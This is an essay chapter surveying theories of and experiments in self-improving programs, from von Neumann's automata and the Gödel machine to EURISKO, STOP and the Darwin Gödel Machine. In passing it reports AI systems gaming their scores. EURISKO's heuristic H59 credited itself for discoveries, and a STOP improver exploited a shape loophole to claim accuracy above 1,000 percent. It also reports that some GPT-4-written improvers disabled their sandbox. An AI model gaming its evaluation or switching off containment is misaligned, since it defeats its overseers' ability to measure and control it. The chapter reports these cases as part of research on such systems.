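Soares based his thresholds on what happened to apes and on how closely the sciences resemble one another. Other researchers have looked for a threshold in logic and the theory of computation, where one proof can cover every possible machine. Most begin with a machine that contains a description of itself. That ability is close to all-or-nothing, but also easy to get. The hard part of self-improvement seems to be telling good changes from bad ones, and the proofs are much less help with that.

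### Machines that build machines

Von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, suggested that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build ones as complex as themselves or more so. He arrived at this by reconciling two beliefs that both seemed obvious to him but contradict each other. A machine that builds another must hold a full description of it, plus the equipment to follow the description, so complexity should fall with each generation, just as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Yet plants and animals have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complex.

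Von Neumann then designed, on paper, a machine above that level. It floats in a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, such as girders, contracting muscles, and organs that weld or cut. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death, describes three units and a tape.

- Unit A is a constructor. If you give it a tape listing the steps for building some machine X, it collects parts and builds X.
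- Unit B is a copier. It duplicates any tape without following the instructions on it.
- Unit C is a controller. It has B copy the tape, has A build X from one copy, attaches another copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

Now let X be A, B and C together. The machine builds a second A, B and C and gives it a tape describing all three, so the offspring can do the same. This isn't circular, because each unit works for any X, so von Neumann could design all three before the tape describing them existed. He compared the tape to a gene. A reads it as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it.

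None of the three units can reproduce itself. If you had seen only a factory and a copying machine, you might not have guessed that adding a simple controller would create a system that can reproduce. This is probably the best formal illustration of a missing gear.

The design can also change over time. Suppose the tape describes an extra device D as well, and a random error alters that part of the tape. The offspring then have a different device, D′, and pass it on to their own offspring. An error in the part describing A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. But the machine copies a harmful D′ as faithfully as a useful one. A more complex machine also needs a longer tape, which the parent doesn't write. Von Neumann wrote that the process can become explosive "if properly arranged", and in living things natural selection provides that arrangement.

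Von Neumann guessed that the minimum number of parts was in the millions, but admitted that he had no good estimate. Copying alone needs much less machinery than his design included. A passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls a constructor that can build anything "absurdly overkill" for self-replication. But according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, he considered replication trivial, since growing crystals do a version of it, and was looking for the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection can work. On that reading, his threshold is the point at which changes can be inherited, and it doesn't explain where good changes come from.

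### A program that prints itself

In software, a description of oneself takes one line. Here is an example in the programming language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

When you run it, it prints exactly that line. The text between the quotation marks serves as the tape. The final command inserts this text, including its quotation marks, into itself at `%r`, turns `%%` into a single `%`, and prints the result. So the program uses the text twice, as a pattern and as the material that fills it, just as von Neumann's machine both reads and copies its tape. Programmers call such a program a quine.

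The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a much more general result in 1938, now called his second recursion theorem. Let f be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always finishes by producing the text of a program. Kleene showed that for every such f, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. This means you can write a program as if its own full text were already available to it. For example, if f(x) is a program that prints the number of characters in x, then the theorem gives a program that prints its own length.

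The proof is short.

1. For any program u, let d(u) be a program that first works out what u outputs when given u's own text, and then runs that output as a program.
2. Let v be a program that, given x, outputs f(d(x)).
3. Let e be d(v). Running e means running whatever v outputs when given v, which is f(d(v)). But d(v) is e, so running e has the same effect as running f(e).

The proof requires only a universal language, meaning one that can express any computation and can therefore run other programs from their text. Nearly all general-purpose programming languages in use, including Python, are universal. A pocket calculator is not, so there is a real threshold between the two. But people crossed it decades ago, and a quine, which only prints its own source code, does not improve at anything.

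### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving programs since the 1980s, combined this kind of self-reference with a test of whether a change is worth making. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), he described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named it after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements about their own unprovability.

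1. **The initial program.** The machine starts with software that has two main parts. A problem solver, which may be quite bad, deals with the outside world and earns rewards. A proof searcher looks for improvements to the software.
2. **The axioms.** The software includes formal statements of how the hardware changes from one step to the next, which events bring rewards or costs, what the designers know about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the text of the software itself, and the goal. Including its own text causes no paradox, for the same reason that a quine can print itself. The goal is a *utility function*, u, which typically measures the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.
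3. **The proof search.** The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each can add only an axiom or a valid inference to its proof, so no false step gets in. It can also propose a rewriting program, called switchprog.
4. **The target theorem.** The search succeeds when a proof ends in a statement of the form u(switch at t₁) > u(don't switch at t₁), where t₁ is a moment in the near future. On the left, the machine hands control to switchprog at t₁. On the right, it carries on with its present software.
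5. **The self-rewrite.** If there is still time before t₁, the machine waits and then hands over control. Switchprog may overwrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock. It may even replace the goal, but only if the new goal is better by the standard of the old one.

Schmidhuber proved that, if the axioms are consistent and the utility function can be written down formally, every such rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of not switching. A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching, so this value already includes every better rewrite it might find later. Suppose one rewrite would delete the proof searcher and bring a lifetime reward of 110, but the searcher, left alone, would soon find another worth 150.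 Then the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and the machine doesn't make it. If finding the second rewrite would take nearly all of the machine's life, the first might be the right choice.

The same reasoning is meant to cover all the higher levels of self-improvement. Our student of Spanish can study words, study how to study words, study how to find study methods, and so on. In a Gödel machine, such levels collapse into one, as Schmidhuber puts it, because u counts rewards over the machine's whole remaining life, including the effects of all later rewrites. A proof that a rewrite raises u therefore already covers its effect on the machine's ability to improve itself in future, so the levels don't need separate tests.

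The Gödel machine may be the closest that mathematics has come to a Kwisatz Haderach, since humans write one program and then have nothing left to do. But its optimality theorem compares a rewrite only with what the same searcher, using the same axioms, would do otherwise. If the machine never finds a proof that a rewrite would help, it keeps running its initial problem solver, more slowly because of the search.

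### Why nobody runs one at useful scale

Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length. If the language has K instructions, a program of l instructions gets a share of about 1/Kˡ. He proved that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable program would need, but the constant can be enormous. With ten instructions and a program thirty instructions long, it is around 10³⁰. Even if that program took only thirty steps, a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about a million years to finish running it. The machine could in principle shorten its search by rewriting the searcher, but only after finding a first proof. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which useful theorems to supply at the start, so that the searcher would not have to prove everything from scratch.

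Better theorem provers would help with the search, but the machine would still need axioms that describe its environment precisely enough to prove that a rewrite will raise reward over its whole lifetime. Some rewrites are easy to justify. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's routines with almost no downside, which would probably be worthwhile in most environments. A new method of learning languages is much harder to justify, because its value depends on what the languages are like.

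Schmidhuber answered that researchers often prove things about methods for uncertain environments, and that the machine can use the same axioms of probability and treat its own observations as premises. He accepted that it must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, but he didn't think this was a great loss, because humans cannot do much in that case either. I don't think this reply works, because people adopt unproved improvements all the time. The student switched to self-testing because she tried it and remembered more words.

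Schmidhuber's own working programs also relied on trial. His success-story algorithm let a program modify itself, checked from time to time whether reward had come in faster since each modification, and undid those that failed the check. He considered it much weaker in theory than the Gödel machine, but it solved a complex task. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2013) describes AERA, a system that starts from a small amount of code and improves by modelling itself and its surroundings as it gains experience. A prototype learned by watching to hold a real-time conversation with people. The designers prevented the system from changing some of its parts, including the one that manages its motivations. Both systems gave up the guarantee so that they could run in practice, as did the later Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its changes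 on benchmarks.

### An introspection threshold for language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, applied von Neumann's idea to current AI. They noted that when language models revise their own work, the gains usually run out after a few rounds. They conjectured that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can *introspect*, which they define as simulating its own operation and using the results to decide what to change.

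In their construction, f_T simulates a given program for at most T steps, V evaluates the simulation, and M outputs a modified version of the program. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program ω that behaves exactly like M(V(f_T(ω))). Running ω therefore simulates ω for at most T steps, evaluates the simulation and outputs a successor, which can do the same. The limit T is necessary because Kleene's theorem requires a procedure that always finishes, and some programs run forever.

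Zhang and her or his co-authors are easier to follow if their theorems come one at a time.

- **Completeness.** Starting from a program of this kind, some finite chain of working versions leads to any program text whatsoever.
- **Necessity.** If a finite program can deliberately rewrite any part of itself, and gets no copy of its code from outside, then it must contain a description of itself and something that can read the description.
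- **Undecidability.** No procedure can determine, for every possible successor, whether it is an improvement.
- **Equivalence.** If V accepts only proved improvements and M is a proof searcher, the program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, and Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies to it.

They also showed that successors inherit the self-describing structure as long as each edit follows certain rules. Under those rules, a line of programs crosses the threshold "exactly once", which is the single-step view in mathematical form.

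The completeness theorem is weaker than its name suggests. In the proof, the program goes through every possible string, accepting each one, until the desired text appears in its memory, and then it becomes that text. Typing out every possible string would eventually produce a great novel in the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not guarantee better performance, which depends on V and M.

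The necessity theorem depends heavily on its two conditions. A system that could rewrite everything except its interpreter would not meet the first, but it might still improve for a very long time. A program that opens its own source file on a disk does not meet the second, even though it has full access to its own code. The paper accepts that the theorem does not cover such a program, but argues that the program is not autonomous because it depends on outside support.

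Zhang and colleagues conclude that current language models show only "quasi-introspection". Models have partial knowledge of their own abilities, predict their own behaviour weakly, detect their own errors unreliably and make only shallow changes to themselves. The evidence they review is mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained to predict it. In another, covering 21 models, researchers found no sign that a model knew more about its own judgements of grammar than a similar model did. Zhang and colleagues also note that a language model has no established way to read or control its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that there are far too many of them to fit into its input.

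The paper presents this verdict as an assessment of the architecture that does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. The theorem applies directly to the ordinary code that surrounds a language model in an AI agent, so a programmer could make that code self-describing today. Whether the self-description must include the weights depends on what counts as the system that is improving. People can't read out the connections in their own brains, so by this standard they would probably be quasi-introspective too. The paper leaves open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual, and it rates today's models by degree (partial, weak, unreliable, shallow).

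### Improvement without a self-model

Evolution is a counterexample to an introspection threshold. A bacterium carries a description of itself in its genes, but it has no model of how it works and cannot predict what a mutation will do. The descendants of such organisms still improved over billions of years, and some evolved into humans.

Zhang and colleagues reply that random mutations are not changes that the organism computes, and they place blind change in von Neumann's degenerative regime, below the threshold. This is a mistake, because von Neumann's machine is above the threshold and evolves through random errors on its tape, as they explain earlier in the paper. They could say instead that no organism improves itself, because it is the population that improves, under selection by its environment. That distinction is fair, but it means that a system below their threshold can go on improving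 indefinitely, as long as something outside it does the selecting.

They give a similar reply about external rewards, which they argue can replace the evaluator V but can't give a system the ability to rewrite its own code. A system that relies on such rewards, they add, still depends on an external judge. But scientists also depend on an external judge, since they test their ideas by experiment, and science can still improve its own methods.

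This suggests that judgement is scarcer than self-reference. Suppose that a program proposes changes to itself, that one in a hundred would help, and that each of the others would do as much harm as a helpful one does good. A test accepts 95 percent of the helpful changes and 5 percent of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the program adopts 95 helpful changes and 495 harmful ones, so it gets worse. If the test accepts only 0.1 percent of the harmful changes, the program adopts 95 helpful changes and about 10 harmful ones, so it gets better. The program improves only if the test accepts fewer than about 1 percent of the harmful changes. This is a threshold, but the test's accuracy can rise smoothly across it.

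The undecidability theorem doesn't prevent this kind of progress, because it rules out a test that is right about every possible program. A self-improving system needs only a test that is right often enough about the changes it considers. Proof is the most reliable test, but it is rarely available. Even with proof, a machine cannot fully certify a successor that reasons the same way it does, because a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness. Zhang and colleagues settle for approximate trust over the T simulated steps, so their method can miss harm that appears later.

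### Deutsch and the creation of explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, believes thinking is an all-or-nothing capacity that has little to do with rewriting code. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he defined thinking as creating explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argued that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Updating probabilities isn't enough, because it can only choose among guesses that somebody has already made. He concluded that every thinking entity, human or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way.

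Deutsch does not expect machines to reach this capacity by accumulating abilities. He wrote that giving AIs more and more predetermined functions will not add up to generality, and a summary of one of his talks, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." In another essay, *Creative blocks*, he described what distinguishes human brains as "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". His main example of AI was the chess engine, which improved as programmers increasingly restricted its search to promising moves. The example already described language models poorly, because they learn to continue text on any subject.

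Deutsch's argument from universality addresses a separate question, whether an AGI could have thoughts that humans can't. He reasoned that all thinking is computation, and that any universal computer can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory. Human brains can therefore think anything that an AGI can, and technology can make up any difference in speed or memory. If he is right, recursive self-improvement could never produce a mind whose thoughts are beyond us in principle. But the argument treats two machines as equally capable even if one needs an hour for a computation and the other needs a million years, and for most purposes that difference would matter a great deal. The argument also doesn't show that the ability to create explanations can't come in degrees. A commenter on *Creative blocks* argued that it does, because creativity must be some form of search and search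 becomes more efficient with experience.

Deutsch agrees that the quest for understanding is a search in the broadest sense, but he thinks it differs from other searches because nobody fixes the objective in advance. A thinker chooses and revises its own goals and its own standards for judging ideas. So he too puts the difficulty in judgement, but he requires more than Zhang and colleagues do, because a thinker must also be able to improve the standards it judges by.

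Deutsch thinks the capacity is all-or-nothing and is the essential thing that AI lacks, but having it does not guarantee rapid progress. Our ancestors could think long before they had anything like science, and they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that used people's creativity to copy traditions faithfully and punished anyone who tried something new. This makes his claim as hard to test as the binary view of general intelligence, because a lack of achievements can't show that a machine lacks the capacity. Deutsch also doubts that tests help create an AGI, because a program trained to pass one would be pursuing somebody else's objective.

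## Programs that rewrite their own code, from EURISKO to the Darwin Gödel Machine

While theorists argued about what self-improving programs would need, a few programmers built them. Lenat, who later started Cyc, was one of the earliest. He faced two problems that have troubled nearly everyone since. Most changes to a complicated program make it worse, and a program that can edit its own rules can also edit how its score is calculated.

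### AM and EURISKO

Lenat's first program of this kind, AM, appeared in 1976 and explored elementary mathematics. He gave it some concepts from set theory and 243 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing what to investigate and judging the results. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program. Its program for "set of sets", for example, checked that an object was a set whose members were all sets. By replacing "set" with "list" in that program, AM got a test for lists of lists, and it could then look for examples and patterns among them. It eventually rediscovered arithmetic. Lenat attached little significance to this, because AM already had the concept of a bag (a set that can contain the same thing more than once), which is a natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

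AM's discoveries then dried up. Lenat first thought this was because it kept moving into new areas with its old heuristics and couldn't make new ones to suit them. The obvious remedy seemed to be to have the program explore heuristics as another subject. This was close to a Kwisatz Haderach argument, because Lenat thought one missing ability, improving its own methods of discovery, was holding back a promising program.

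EURISKO was his attempt to supply that ability. Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983) how the program stored every concept as a *unit*, a record with dozens of named slots. A heuristic's slots held its conditions, its actions, a record of how it had performed, and a "worth" between 0 and 1000. Other units had a worth too. When EURISKO was designing warships for a game, the energy gun's worth fell from 500 to 100 because players could buy enough armour to make a ship immune to it, and ships that carried the gun kept losing.

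Because heuristics were units like any others, one heuristic could operate on another. Lenat gave the example of a heuristic called H12.

1. H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record, so EURISKO added the job to its list of tasks.
2. H12 had a preliminary condition that joined several tests with AND. EURISKO made a new version with OR in its place.
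3. The new version passed its preliminary condition much more often, but it turned out to be relevant no more often than before.
4. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. EURISKO followed each new rule only some of the time while it kept records of the results, and two of them became permanent.

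This is learning to learn on a small scale, because EURISKO became less likely to repeat a bad kind of change when it next tried to improve a heuristic.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat had never played the game, whose rules ran to more than a hundred pages. He entered 146 units describing it and a starting fleet of twenty large ships that looked good. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and used the differences between winners and losers to write design rules that guided later changes.

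After about 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. Most other players brought about twenty big ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle EURISKO lost nearly three ships for every one it sank, and it still had about 46 when the enemy had one left. It won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, which made most of its best designs illegal or useless, but it won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

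EURISKO's second win is better evidence of learning to learn than its first, because some of its general heuristics still applied after the rules changed. One was that the best choice in fleet design is usually close to an extreme but not quite at it. EURISKO used this heuristic to quickly find a key ship for the new fleet.

Lenat did much of the judging himself. About every twelve hours of running, he looked through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Many of the winning ideas also exploited loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, which left enough crew (100) after the first hit.

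Finding loopholes helped EURISKO in a war game, but it also found them in its own scoring. One new heuristic, H59, rose to a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that whenever a new conjecture had a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He could not just write a safeguard, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have changed the safeguard too. Instead, he protected a small part of the code from changes by the rest. He had also allowed EURISKO to modify the code that chose its tasks, and reported that this "always resulted in bugs".

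### Why progress stalled

For years, Lenat got terrible results from applying heuristics to heuristics, and working out why also showed him what had made AM succeed. Many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one often produces another. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change mostly produced nonsense. Heuristics had this problem from the start, because many of their IF and THEN parts ran to more than a page of code.

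Lenat fixed this by splitting the code into smaller pieces. Many heuristics ended by printing something, for instance, so he gave them a separate slot for final printing and removed the shared details from each one. After many such revisions, the average piece of code in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and small changes to the code began to produce useful heuristics again. EURISKO still needed a new kind of slot for about every seven heuristics it found.

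In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown centred their explanation on representation, the form in which a program stores its knowledge. They also asked where the meaning of AM's discoveries lay. If the close fit between Lisp and mathematics accounts for much of AM's success, then some of the credit belongs to the people who designed Lisp.

On this diagnosis, EURISKO could revise its own heuristics from the beginning, but too few of the revisions were good. The proportion of good revisions varied by degree, rising when Lenat improved the representation and falling when the program's ideas outgrew it.

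The cure was also only partial. EURISKO spent about 500 hours on mathematics and considered a thousand new concepts. Two hundred were interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot, but none of the heuristics was a powerful new one for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already exhausted the subject, or that he had represented it too rigidly.

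In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) noted that AM had not led to a generation of automated super-mathematicians, but gave Lenat credit for trying to explain its problems. This was unusual in a field where researchers tended to abandon a project after a few impressive examples. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies on why it succeeded and failed. Lenat's diagnosis is plausible, but he was judging his own program. He admitted that his account of which subjects suit such programs was circular, because he had derived it from the same successes and failures it was meant to explain.

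Yudkowsky counted EURISKO among the self-improvement loops that peter out. His 2008 post *Recursion Magic* attributes its failure to a lack of insight, meaning abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. This is compatible with Lenat's explanation, since a person who understands a page of code can change it sensibly, whereas EURISKO needed the page cut into short pieces before its changes were likely to work.

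A reader commenting on the post asked whether there was any evidence that insight helps with understanding and creating intelligences, since recursion isn't powerful unless it does. There was little evidence in 2008. Language models have since made the question easier to test, because they are trained on a great deal of code and have learned something about which changes tend to help.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

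In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) let a language model propose the changes. STOP is built around an *improver*, a program I that takes a scoring function u, a solution s to some task, and access to a language model L, and returns a new solution I(u, s, L) that should score higher. They wrote a simple first improver, which asks the model for several rewrites of s and returns the one with the highest score.

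An improver is also a piece of code, so it can take the place of s. For this they needed a way to score improvers, and they used the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of tasks. If we write that score as û, each round of self-improvement is

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The current improver takes its own code as the solution to improve, prompts the model for better versions, scores them and returns the best one, which becomes the improver for the next round.

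Their main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string's label depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The program must predict the correct labels of new strings. The first improver scored about 61 percent with GPT-4, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. They then applied one of the better improvers from round four, without further changes, to five other tasks. It beat the original improver on all five. On 3-SAT, which asks for values that make a logical formula true, the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent.

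GPT-4 had therefore found better search methods that also worked on tasks not used during the self-improvement. Most were familiar, such as keeping the best few solutions and developing each further, or imitating evolution by combining and mutating solutions. Some had apparently not been applied to language models before GPT-4's training data ended. But the gains appear to have come largely from applying GPT-4's existing knowledge, so this kind of self-improvement may slow down once the improver uses the best methods GPT-4 can supply.

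Weaker models did badly in the same loop. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3 percent, and the average score fell. Its ideas were generally reasonable, but it implemented them wrongly or too simply, and it sometimes damaged the improver's own code. Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights, declined more slowly, partly because most of its changes were small and harmless. All three models could edit an improver, but GPT-4 wrote better code, which was enough to make the loop raise scores instead of lowering them. This threshold resembles von Neumann's critical size, but it is a level of programming skill.

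Zelikman and colleagues did not count their system as full recursive self-improvement because the model's weights, the outer loop and the scoring method never changed. One improver also exploited a loophole by returning its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which gave it an accuracy of over 1,000 percent. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new versions of the improver, and 42 of them turned off the sandbox that limited what they could do. Adding a warning did not reduce the number.

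### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that proposed the introspection threshold) applied the idea to a *coding agent*, which is a language model together with ordinary code that gives it tools and organises its work. The first agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof before each change, but Zhang and colleagues required only a test. They kept the resulting agents in an archive, which started with only the first agent.

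1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. **Propose a change.** Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads a log of the parent failing at a task. It then describes one general improvement in the form of a bug report.
3. **Rewrite the code.** The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
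4. **Test the child.** The child tries ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries fifty more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. **Keep or discard it.** The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight in the first step is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

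An agent's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves only 20 percent. A good agent therefore becomes less likely to be chosen as it gains working children, but no agent's chance ever falls to zero.

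The tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. At that time, the best human-designed open-source agent for the same language model scored 51.0 percent on the same tasks, and some commercial agents did better.

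On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the small sample used in the search, but from 14.2 to only 30.7 percent on the whole benchmark. Some of the gap between 38.0 and 30.7 percent is probably luck, because the highest scorer out of dozens of agents on a small sample tends to be one that happened to do well on it.

The changes were the kind a competent engineer might make. The agent gained the ability to view a few lines of a file at a time and replace particular pieces of text. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose among them, and it tried again if its solution had altered only the tests and not the program.

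The agent could not change Claude's weights, the benchmark, the instructions for diagnosing failures, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues left it to future work to give the agent control of that outer loop.

### What self-modification contributed

The experiments included versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine with one feature removed. In the most informative of these, the first agent made all the changes. Its descendants became better at programming tasks, but they never wrote the next generation themselves.

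| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench. A version without recursion gained 19, and letting improved agents make the later improvements added the other 11. The archive of earlier agents made more difference than recursion, and people wrote the code that ran it, which the agents could not edit. Without the archive, the agents could still rewrite themselves, but one bad change hurt the versions that followed, and the score hardly rose.

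The full system also had the advantage of a larger budget. A run in which the first agent made all the changes cost about $10,000, less than half as much as a full run. It cost about $530 for each point gained, against about $730 for the full system. Zhang and colleagues report that the cheaper version's gains tapered off quickly, so more money might not have closed the gap, but they did not run the two versions on equal budgets.

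A better measure of the ability to improve is how often an agent produces a working child. In the full system, 41 of the 80 children could still edit code, compared with 26 when the first agent made all the changes. This suggests that the agents got better at modifying themselves. But self-modification alone did not produce this gain, since the version without an archive also produced only 26 such children.

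Zhang and colleagues then moved the best agent to other language models without letting it adapt. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 percent with the first agent's code and 59.5 percent with the best agent's, and OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23.0 to 33.0 percent. Transfer on Polyglot was much weaker. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8 percent. Gains of about one point are little evidence that the improvements generalise, though Zhang and colleagues count them as such.

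The agent's SWE-bench score also depended on its language model. Eighty rounds of self-modification had brought the score to 50.0 percent, and replacing the model with a newer one, which Anthropic had trained separately, then added 9.5 points at once.

### Changing how the machine picks its parents and its judges

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's coding score as a guide to how good its descendants will be. This is reasonable because self-modification is a coding task, but the score can mislead. Zelikman and colleagues had pointed out that a program that is better at improving solutions to ordinary tasks may not be better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues found that the line leading to their best agent included agents that scored worse than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56.

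Wang and colleagues built the Huxley Gödel Machine to address this problem. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it judges an agent by its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 45 percent and its descendants average 40, while agent B scores 35 percent and its descendants average 48. You would choose A as the next parent based on individual scores, but B based on clades. Judging by clade is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea, in which the value of a rewrite includes everything the machine might do afterwards. But you learn little about an agent's clade until you have produced and tested some descendants.

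*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the evaluator instead. A fixed benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach its maximum or as agents find loopholes in it, and some tasks, such as writing a research paper, have no direct benchmark. But a system that reviews papers can be tested on papers that people supply with known verdicts. The Red Queen system evolves reviewers and writers together and uses the reviewers to score the writers. When a better reviewer replaces an old one, the AI-written papers that the old one wrongly accepted become test material. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human-written and AI-written papers. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

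So the judge can improve too, but the system still checks its reviewers against verdicts it did not produce. This restriction is weaker than Lenat's protected code but serves the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on introspection, write that no deployed system has convincingly reached Yampolskiy's level of strong self-improvement.

Other systems can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Gödel Agent does this by replacing its own functions in memory while it runs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which creates its own tools while it works on a task. Hyperagents extended self-modification beyond programming, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Hyperagents and Gödel Agent with gains across several domains. EURISKO could edit its control code too, but its attempts always ended in bugs. Language models have made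 this kind of editing workable because they are much better programmers than EURISKO was, as you would expect from Yudkowsky's explanation in terms of insight.

### AlphaEvolve and the model underneath

None of these systems changes the weights of its language model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, came closer to improving the model itself. It prompts Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically, and includes the best programs in later prompts. DeepMind's engineers applied it to a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini. It made the routine 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 percent.

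This is a loop, because Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models, but it is a weak one. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1 percent, and DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said each turn of the loop took months. People also chose the routine, wrote the test for it and trained the next model. A faster routine lets a developer do the same training for less money, or more training for the same money, but it does not change the model's learning algorithm.

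### Do later rounds bring more?

If self-improvement compounds, later rounds should bring larger gains, or the same gains with less time and computing. The experiments do not show this. The Self-Taught Optimizer's average score rose for the first few rounds, but individual runs sometimes got worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine had not levelled off by round 56, since it later found an agent that beat all its predecessors. But Zhang and colleagues did not report that progress sped up, and they left open whether a longer run would have kept improving. The machine's better agents also tended to use more computing, so later rounds needed more of it.

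The measurements are not ideal for detecting acceleration. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so even an agent that was improving ever faster would appear to slow down near the top. Eighty rounds may also be too few. But a strong feedback loop should have produced some sign of acceleration in the middle of the scale, where there was room to improve. The rise from 20 to 50 percent with a frozen model looks more like engineers steadily improving a tool.

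The single-step view has trouble explaining why programs have been able to revise their own methods of improvement since EURISKO without gaining the rest of intelligence. The results depended on how often the proposed changes were good and how well they could be judged, and both improved gradually. The gradual view has to allow for the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which shows that a gradual increase in skill can turn a failing self-improvement loop into a working one.

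Someone who believes in a missing step can reply that these programs never changed the learning that matters. They rewrote the code around a neural network but left its weights and training procedure the same. Such changes can improve a system's performance without changing how the network learns. This is a fair reply, and it moves the missing capacity from the surrounding code to the network's own way of learning.

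## Learning to learn in neural networks

A neural network learns from experience, but people normally choose its learning procedure. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to make networks improve that procedure too, and ordinary training partly achieves this.

### Two loops

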